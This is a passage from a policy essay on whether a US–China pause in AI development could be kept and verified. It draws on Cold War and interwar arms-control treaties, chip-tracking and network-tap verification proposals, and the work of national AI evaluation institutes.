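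Nobody knows how long a lead in AI would have to be to prove decisive. A few months might be enough if the leader could use them to disable its rival's data centres, but even a year might not be if the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Gan's baseline treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the paused leader. If the leader waits out the 36 months and then restarts, however, it still finishes first, at month 39.6. So breaking out benefits the follower only if it can use its temporary lead before then.

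The agreement lasts longer if the two countries expect equal control from a race, as Gan's baseline assumes. If the leader could expect 55 percent, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would end at month 10.8. At 60 percent it would end at month 2.9, and above about 62 percent, by the same formulas, it could not start.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

Most of Gan's results imply that equality makes a pause harder to keep, but the United States and the Soviet Union limited their main nuclear weapons only once they were roughly equal. In January 1964, Washington proposed a verified freeze on both sides' nuclear missiles and bombers, but Moscow refused because the United States had more weapons, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. Washington proposed talks again in December 1966. According to *SALT Treaties*, Moscow hesitated until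 May 1968, when it could expect to match the American numbers soon. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks, which began in November 1969.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, limited each side's defences against missiles to two sites and 200 interceptors, later cut to 100. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the land-based totals as 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet, with submarine-launched missiles capped at 710 and 950. Both governments accepted the higher Soviet limits as parity because the United States had more bombers and was fitting several warheads to each missile.

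Gan's unequal shares help explain why Moscow waited. The Soviet Union had little to gain from the 1964 freeze, which would have fixed it in second place while it was catching up. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, accepts this account of Soviet behaviour but argues that China should negotiate over AI now, while it is behind, because it is vulnerable to a pre-emptive American attack. In Gan's game, fear of attack would make an agreement easier if that fear lowered only the payoff from racing. But a deal that left China in second place would also lower China's payoff from cooperating.

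Secure retaliation is the usual explanation for why nuclear limits remained workable between equals. By the late 1960s each side could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other, so a modest lead in missiles gave neither a decisive advantage. The Soviet Union had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year. If it had secretly continued at that rate under the limits, a year of cheating would have enlarged its missile force by less than a tenth and left American submarines able to strike back. In Gan's terms, a decisive lead would have taken many years to build. The ABM Treaty helped keep such a lead difficult to build by limiting missile defences, because effective defences could have made a first strike worthwhile.

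American behaviour fits this explanation only partly. Green shows in *The Revolution that Failed* that Washington kept pursuing the ability to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos throughout the 1970s, which it had no reason to do if extra weapons were useless. Green concludes that American leaders thought the nuclear balance was delicate and that an advantage could bring political benefits. Mahnken agrees in *Book Review Roundtable* that they did not take the stalemate for granted.

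Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate SALT, changed his mind about the value of strategic superiority. "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" he asked in 1974, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger’s Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*. By 1979 he thought American superiority had been valuable and worried that the Soviet Union would soon have it instead, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024).

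Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, replies that leaders may seek an advantage without being able to use it. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for concessions, but the alert had no effect on the Soviet leadership. Perkovich also credits the ABM Treaty and later limits on missiles with stabilizing the competition for 30 years.

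Secure retaliation seems to explain well why governments could tolerate some risk of cheating, but it does not explain the timing or narrow scope of the agreements. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, emphasizes politics. Both powers wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading and to preserve their own dominance. Nixon also doubted that he could keep up with the Soviet Union in launcher numbers, since the Senate had approved money for his missile defence system by a single vote in 1969. He accepted limits on launchers, where the Soviet Union was gaining, and kept building in areas of American strength, such as multiple warheads.

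An AI pause would have to cover the technology itself, which SALT I left largely unrestricted. It would also need some equivalent of secure retaliation, so that neither country could gain much from a lead of a few months. The two countries' nuclear forces may already deter an outright attack. They would help less against a rival that used its lead to dominate the world economy or to find and disable those forces.

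When the Interim Agreement's five years ran out in 1977, both governments announced that they would keep to its limits while they negotiated a successor. Gan's game leaves out this kind of continuity because it treats each review as a separate decision. Governments that expect to renew an agreement have more to lose by cheating, so a pause might outlast Gan's dates.

### Naval limits among five powers

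SALT I had two parties, but other navies still affected it. The Soviet Union declared that it could add submarines if America's NATO allies did, and the United States rejected the claim. Gan's game has only two players, so it cannot represent this problem. The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 had up to five parties.

In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed that the largest navies stop building battleships for ten years and scrap those under construction. He wanted total tonnages in the ratio 10:10:6 for the United States, Britain and Japan, according to 1914-1918-online. The Five-Power Treaty of February 1922 adopted that ratio and allowed France and Italy each about a third of the American total.

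Japan had asked for a higher share. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan accepted the lower one partly because an arms race would have strained its economy and because the treaty also shrank the American fleet. In return, Britain and the United States agreed not to strengthen their forward bases in the western Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that this left Japan dominant in its own region. Japan, the weaker party, wanted that dominance more than equal numbers, so it could sign without them.

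Because there were several navies, the balance also depended on which of them might combine. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, and under the 10:10:6 ratio their joint fleets would have outnumbered the American one by eight to five. A separate treaty among the United States, Britain, Japan and France replaced the alliance. Had the alliance remained, the United States would have had much less reason to accept equality with Britain.

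The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships held, but it did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and competition moved to cruisers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to these ships for Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy, which had the smallest navies of the five signatories, stayed out of that part because Italy demanded equality with France and France refused. Britain had to consider both of their fleets, so the London treaty included an escape clause. Any of the three could exceed its limits if a country outside the agreement built ships that threatened its security, and the other two could then raise theirs in proportion. A dispute between France and Italy could therefore have undone the agreement among the other three.

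Japan ended the system. Its navy resented the lower ratio, and in December 1934 the government gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. Japan demanded equality at a second London conference and walked out in January 1936 when the others refused. Britain, France and the United States then signed a treaty that limited the size of ships and guns but not the number of ships, and by 1938 they had used its escape clauses to allow bigger battleships. Costlow argues that the 1922 limits had merely confirmed what the governments already wanted. Japan's exit fits that view, since the treaty did not restrain Japan once its politics had changed.

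Naval limits gave countries time to respond if a rival broke or left the treaty, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that was hard to hide, and Japan had to give two years' notice to leave. An AI pause would lack this advantage. If three AI blocs agreed to pause, each would have to watch two rivals, and any two could break the agreement together. If watching two rivals cost twice as much as watching one, Gan's baseline agreement could not start unless the countries gained correspondingly more from avoiding a three-way race.

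## Verifying limits across separate supply chains

The naval powers could count one another's battleships without sending inspectors. Data centres are also large and visible, but nobody outside can tell whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to train a forbidden model. In Gan's game, a pause holds only if monitoring uncovers breakouts often enough without burdening either country more than it will accept. Some proposed verification methods would work only if both countries trusted the same chipmakers.

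### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a country's declared compute produced the models the country says it did, and that those models meet the agreed rules. They also have to rule out undeclared compute, which could be unreported time on known chips or an entire hidden data centre. The paper's proposals cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

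| Method | What inspectors collect | What it can show | Readiness | What it needs from chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production records | factory and sales records | how many chips exist and who first received them | usable now where makers cooperate | a shared supply chain, or access to each side's factories |
| Visits to data centres | chip counts, camera footage | that declared chips exist and stay put | could start at once | nothing |
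| Location signals | timed replies from each chip | roughly where a chip is | needs more secure chips | a maker both sides trust |
| On-chip logs | records kept by the chip itself | which model and code it ran | partly built, insecure against states | a maker both sides trust |
| Network taps | fingerprints of data on the cables | whether declared work matches the traffic | designs, with small demonstrations planned | nothing, given physical access |
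| Power sensors and re-running | power readings, samples of past work | whether declared work accounts for all chip time | unsolved technical problems | nothing, but needs computers both sides trust |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | testimony from staff | any violation that staff know about | usable now, reliability unclear | nothing |
| National intelligence | satellite images, intercepts, informants | hidden sites and diverted chips | in use now | nothing |

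Baker and colleagues think several of these methods could each verify an agreement alone, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. They relied on existing literature, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, which provide little evidence of how the devices would perform against a determined government.

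### Counting and locating the chips

A count of the world's chips would start at the factory. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC's delivery records and Nvidia's sales records therefore cover most of these chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because a hidden site might escape detection and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. Inspectors could start immediately, without new technology, if governments let them visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave.

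A chip could also prove its location remotely. Servers around the world would send it messages, and it would sign each reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from within 150 kilometres of the server. But anyone who extracted the key could sign replies from somewhere else, making the chip appear to be there.

A second supply chain makes it much harder to complete a count of AI chips. SMIC and Huawei would have to open their factories and records to foreign auditors. Without that access, other governments would have to estimate Huawei's output, as Epoch AI did based on the supply of memory chips. That method will become less reliable as Chinese companies make more of the memory themselves.

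Auditors who arrived in 2029 would also have to reconstruct chip output from earlier years. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar task in North Korea in 1992, when samples from a reprocessing plant indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Chip inspectors would probably depend more on paperwork, such as records of wafer and memory purchases.

Smuggled chips create another gap in verification. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government may not know where these chips are, so it might be unable to prove that it had no secret project even if it wanted a deal. He favors either enforcing the export controls properly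 or repealing them.

### Plan A's tracking estimates

Kokotajlo says that about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres that governments could declare. According to *Introducing Plan A*, investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC for those not in obvious places. A hidden project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

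The AI Futures Project also estimated how much AI compute China could divert if it began a year before the deal. A passage quoted in the discussion of the group's *Plan A* puts the amount at between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's total, assuming that the United States carries out the plan competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is large because the deal begins in 2029, when there are far more chips. In the scenario, China hides its project beneath a hydroelectric power station. The AI Futures Project gives China's project less than a 10 percent chance of winning, because it would have to stay hidden and also progress fast enough.

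Nvidia's output in 2026 (23 million H100-equivalents) and Huawei's (0.88 million) show how much these estimates depend on access to both supply chains. The table below is the author's calculation. Its last column assumes that each tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, which is the project's best guess. The figures in brackets use the ends of the project's 80 percent interval (3.5 and 8 times).

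| What escapes tracking | H100-equivalents unaccounted for | Share of the year's output | How many times slower than a project with the full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of both makers' chips | 360,000 | 1.5% | 26 (10–44) |
| The same, plus a tenth of Huawei's output undeclared | 440,000 | 1.9% | 22 (9–37) |
| The same, plus all of Huawei's output undeclared | 1.2 million | 5.1% | 10 (5–15) |

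If an intelligence explosion would take a year with the full output, it would take about 26 years with 1.5 percent of the chips and about 10 years with 5.1 percent. This calculation pessimistically assumes that one hidden project gets every missing chip. But it covers only one year's production, and a government could hide part of its output every year. Epoch AI considers it possible that Huawei's output could reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 if Chinese memory production grew very rapidly. A tenth of that would exceed Huawei's entire output in 2026.

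Missing chips threaten MIRI's draft agreement more than Plan A. Under Plan A, a hidden project competes with open projects that keep advancing and have most of the world's compute, whereas the MIRI agreement would stop everyone else from advancing. Running together at 40 percent of their rated speed, 360,000 H100s would reach the agreement's upper training threshold in about two hours. In about a month, they could train a model using 100 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. They would also draw roughly half a gigawatt of electricity, so a power station would be a good place to hide them.

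Kokotajlo argues that people who fear hidden projects should fear the present race even more, because if a small secret cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest open projects could probably do it in months. This is a good reason to want a deal, but it does not make the deal easier to verify. A reader of the project's blog also objected that China might gain from cheating even if its hidden project failed, because the deal would have slowed the United States.

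The AI Futures Project admits that its team disagreed about covert projects and remains very uncertain. The team does not know how soon developers could tell whether they can prevent theft of model weights, or how much a hidden project could learn by training on the outputs of open models. Only some of the equipment that would restrict existing chips to running finished models is under development. The team also wants more work on lie detectors and on AI auditors that protect private data.

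### Monitoring built into chips

On-chip monitoring would show most directly what a chip has done. Some chips already have security features that let only approved software start, or that keep data encrypted during processing. With further development, the same features could produce a reliable log of each model and program the chip ran. But Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. A government would have to trust that the chip's maker had not built in a secret way to falsify the log or disable the chip.

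In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. The regulator published no technical evidence, but cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued that adding them would make everyone less secure. It later developed optional software that lets data centre operators check where their chips are.

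Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, so the accusation may have been partly commercial. But the suspicion is reasonable whatever the truth about the H20, because it is very hard to prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains nothing hidden. Washington has restricted Huawei's telecommunications equipment on similar grounds and would be very unlikely to trust a Huawei chip's record of what it had run.

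While China depended on Nvidia, Washington could have made monitoring a condition of sale. Blocs with separate supply chains would each monitor their own chips, and neither would believe the other's logs. Plan A's kill switches, which need a regular code from the rival, have the same weakness. This is one reason Kokotajlo also proposes putting data centres within the rival's physical reach.

### Devices both sides can inspect

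A government could avoid trusting the rival's chips by attaching its own monitoring devices to the cables between them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes such a system for MIRI. It would work in three steps:

- A network tap copies the traffic on a cable and computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspecting country receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
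- The inspectors later pick hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed computer system inside the facility, where any substitution would produce the wrong hash.
- The system reruns the work and releases only an answer agreed in advance, such as whether an approved model was doing a permitted task.

The inspecting country computes the hashes on its own hardware. The operator receives a copy of everything the inspectors' devices send out and checks it for leaks on its own hardware. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple analogue ones, which inspectors can examine. The system could be fitted to both Nvidia and Huawei chips. It still requires guards, cameras and random inspections, because someone could rewire the equipment.

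Random checks can be sparse because a cheater has to avoid every one of them. If inspectors check one record in 10,000 and recognise every false one they see, an operator who falsifies 50,000 records has less than a 1 percent chance of escaping detection. It is harder to decide whether a mismatch comes from cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray. A government will soon wreck the agreement if it treats every fault as cheating, but it will deter nobody if it accepts every excuse. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure for investigating mismatches but does not yet have one.

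*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that taps every wire carrying information into or out of a data centre. Taps on the much heavier traffic inside would probably have to start by sampling it. The taps would add about 0.2 to 1.5 percent to the cost of the data centre, according to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Most of the technology already exists in ordinary network hardware, but Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers were still planning small demonstrations.

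Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method, which limits how much data can leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to customers but not the constant updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would not need to see any code. The method would do less to stop reinforcement learning, in which chips spend much of their time generating text.

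*Introducing Plan A* estimates that monitoring technology for data centres would take one or two years to develop. Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them. Even under the optimistic estimate, governments would have to fund the work before they had decided to sign anything.

### Staff, informants and satellites

People who work on a forbidden project can reveal it no matter who made its chips. An agreement could protect and reward whistleblowers, and let inspectors interview researchers about their work. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple and ready to use, but whether they succeed depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal those people are. A government could staff a hidden project with people it trusts and threaten their families to keep them quiet. Better lie detectors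 would help inspectors, but they would also help a government find dissenters.

Intelligence agencies would keep monitoring data centers even without an agreement. Satellite images can show construction, cooling equipment and power lines, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one independent check among several. The images can help find a site or estimate its size, but they cannot show which model is running inside.

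Plan A's public research logs would let rival companies and governments notice a dangerous experiment almost immediately. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by auditors, who might miss a short experiment or fail to understand what they saw. But the logs would speed up detection only for experiments run on declared chips.

### Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare

If these cost estimates are roughly right, money is unlikely to prevent verification. Governments have a stronger reason to refuse inspections because of what inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that governments usually fail to limit weapons because the openness needed to prove compliance also exposes military secrets. Gan's game leaves out the value of such secrets, but in Coe and Vaynman's theory they matter most, and the cost of paying inspectors is usually negligible.

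Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If the first state admits no inspectors, a deal is possible only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

Here *k* is the cost of trying to arm, *λ* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that the other state detects a failed attempt. *S* is what the two states together save by keeping the deal, and also the most the watching state could offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off the cheat is if it arms than if the deal collapses, and *δ* is the value of the next period relative to the present one. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

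Inspections raise *τ*, which makes cheating less attractive. But they may also show the inspecting state where to strike, and the deal holds only if that state prefers keeping it to using what it has learned. When inspections reveal too much, no level of access is acceptable to both governments.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him. That agency was also responsible for hiding weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to visit. The United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

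Civilian uses make verification harder. Between the world wars, factories that built commercial aircraft could switch quickly to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required close inspection. Britain refused such inspection, partly because it would have revealed how low its military stocks were. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that cooperation is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and both are widespread. AI chips fit that description well, since the same data centre might serve banks, train a new model and analyse targets for an army.

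Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could help: better ways to monitor from outside, more open societies, and a third party that inspects everything but reports only whether a state has complied. Using a third party requires both governments to believe that the inspectors are honest and that there are no spies among them, which Iraq had reason to doubt. Cankaya's sealed system would use a machine for the same job, if both sides could trust how it was built.

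### Missile inspections and the Biological Weapons Convention

The United States and the Soviet Union never shared a supply chain for missiles, but they still inspected each other's. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. The United States had first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own most sensitive plants.

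The treaty instead gave each side a permanent post outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, which looked much like it. American inspectors used a sensor that could tell the two apart without revealing the SS-25's design. Cankaya's system likewise releases only an agreed answer. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START I, a treaty limiting long-range weapons, until it expired in 2009.

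Coe and Vaynman argue that the INF agreement became possible because both governments found that inspections would reveal less than they had feared. But Mikhail Gorbachev's government also had political reasons to overrule its generals, so better procedures may not have been enough on their own. The case still shows that access to a rival's factory can replace a shared supplier. A similar arrangement for AI could place American auditors at SMIC and Chinese ones at TSMC, though Taiwan would have to agree.

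The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen without inspections. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed, then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation.

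In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Insiders can therefore expose a very large secret, but in this case it took well over a decade, and an AI agreement might have only months to detect a violation.

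Governments later negotiated inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would fail to catch cheats while endangering the secrets of its biodefence programme and drug companies. This is close to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Biology also resembles AI because much of the forbidden work looks like ordinary research. Frontier AI is easier to monitor in one important way, because it still needs thousands of scarce chips, while a biological weapons laboratory can use common equipment.

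### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed up to 18 inspections a year and gave every missile an identification number. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused and suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits without inspections, and the United States responded by withholding information of its own.

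In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended, also without verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump said the idea sounded good but apparently gave no formal reply. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals. Six days later, Wolf (2026) reported in *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits* that Russia would respect the old limits if the United States did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking, but predicts that both will deploy more weapons.

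Russia suspended New START over the war in Ukraine, which had little to do with nuclear limits, and a dispute over Taiwan or trade could likewise lead a government to suspend an AI agreement. Promises could keep the nuclear limits in place for a while because satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers. Satellites can count data centres too, but if inspectors left, neither government could be sure for long what the other was using its chips for.

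## Evaluation institutes without a shared standard

The American inspectors at Votkinsk could rely on a sensor because both governments had agreed on what separated a banned missile from a permitted one. Governments have no such agreement about AI models. If a deal restricted models that can attack computer networks or help make a biological weapon, someone would have to test each model, and both sides would have to accept the result. Evaluation institutes already do this kind of testing, but most answer to a single government and depend on developers they have no power to compel.

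### From access to action

An institute first needs access to a model, preferably before release and with the safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses to plan an attack may still be able to plan one. Testers then give it tasks, tools and repeated attempts, which takes care because a badly run test makes a model look weaker than it is. They compare the scores with those of other models or human experts and write up a finding. The finding matters only if a developer or government acts on it, for example by delaying the release.

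| Step | Closed model, domestic developer | Closed model, rival bloc | Open-weight model, rival bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | by agreement, or by law where there is one | only if the developer wants it | only if the developer wants it |
| Testing after release | can include versions without safeguards | public version only, if the developer serves that country | anyone with enough chips can do it |
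| Finding | the government can publish or bury it | the developer can dismiss it | others can repeat it if the tests are public |
| Action | delay or withdraw the model | keep it out of the home market | restrict its use at home, but nobody can recall the copies |

In the United States, access to models depends on agreements that developers can refuse. The Commerce Department created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But no one in the government or the companies is legally required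 to act on CAISI's findings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The Commerce Department does have power over American developers. In 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos model and the public version, Fable, over concerns that users could get around their safeguards, KQ2 reports. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among senior officials and business leaders.

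The UK AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers either, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer reports that the documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The institute can therefore influence American companies even though Britain has no authority over them. Such voluntary cooperation is easier to get among allies, and a Chinese developer would have much less reason to give the institute an unreleased model.

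The European Union has more formal power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models on the EU market, test them for serious risks and fine companies that refuse. This gives it leverage over foreign developers, but only those that want European customers.

China also has tests with legal force, but they mostly concern content. Before a company offers a chatbot to the public, it has to show the Cyberspace Administration that the model answers a large bank of questions acceptably. The official list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values".

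China's closest counterpart to the Western institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has mainly represented China in discussions abroad, while its members do the testing. The World AI Cooperation Organization appears to have no role in testing models, judging by Yurieva's account.

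### Secret tests in Washington

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order outlined a voluntary testing framework that was expected to give the government access to some models up to 30 days before release. The White House shares the details only with selected companies (Forlini, 2026), and it has classified the testing standards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). "Trusted partners" will also get early access, but it was unclear in August whether they would include any foreign government, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

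By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head. Officials there had been asked to report informally to the White House, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Critics fear the administration will alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others hope being closer to the president will bring the centre money and influence. In December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

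Classifying the standard is useful because a detailed cyber test can teach attackers what to try, but it also prevents the standard from being shared. Britain might learn enough through its agreement with CAISI to compare results, but Beijing would have to accept an American judgement without knowing what the Americans had measured.

### The international network

The institutes' own forum, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it still had its original ten members in July 2026: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has never been a member, but its researchers meet Western colleagues elsewhere. In Singapore in April 2025, for example,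 people from Tsinghua and American AI companies helped draw up a shared list of research priorities.

The network's joint tests have mostly been experiments with testing methods. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams ran the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. According to Singapore AISI, each team recorded its choices, such as how much randomness to allow and how long an answer could be. The teams could then discuss how differences in method had affected the scores.

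The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists every member except the United States as a participant. The teams tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages and found that safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The AI models that graded the answers were also more reliable in some languages than in others. A third exercise extended the testing to AI agents, with tasks on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

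In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*). The new name dropped the word "safety", as CAISI's had. CAISI hosted the meeting, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote afterwards that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

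The network completed its first guide to best practice in July 2026, covering how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full ability and keep settings comparable between tests. The guide does not set the level of capability at which someone should stop a model. This narrow scope may help if blocs separate, since a Chinese laboratory could follow the published guide without joining anything or accepting a Western view of what is dangerous.

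### American results on Chinese models

CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models. The first, in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better on nearly all of them, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. Later that year CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 40 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, against 73.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. On a broad knowledge test, it scored 89.3 percent against GPT-5's 89.8.

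In April 2026 the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The results below are from six of the nine benchmarks that CAISI (2026) reported.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, partly private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
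| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (a mathematics contest) | 96% | 95% | 96% |

To combine such scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

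*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)))

The centre estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times as high. V4 scored close to GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

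In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 performed about as well as American models released only two months earlier. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on the first three benchmarks in the table, none of which DeepSeek had reported, and by at most 7 points on the other six. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to well-known tests. Another is that a test cannot show much of a gap when every model scores above 90 percent.

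### Testing a rival's open and closed models

CAISI didn't need permission to test V4 because DeepSeek had published the weights, so it ran the model on rented Nvidia chips. Chinese testers can do the same with American open-weight models, but the strongest American models are closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. A Chinese institute that gained access anyway would still face the models' safeguards, and it could not test unreleased models.

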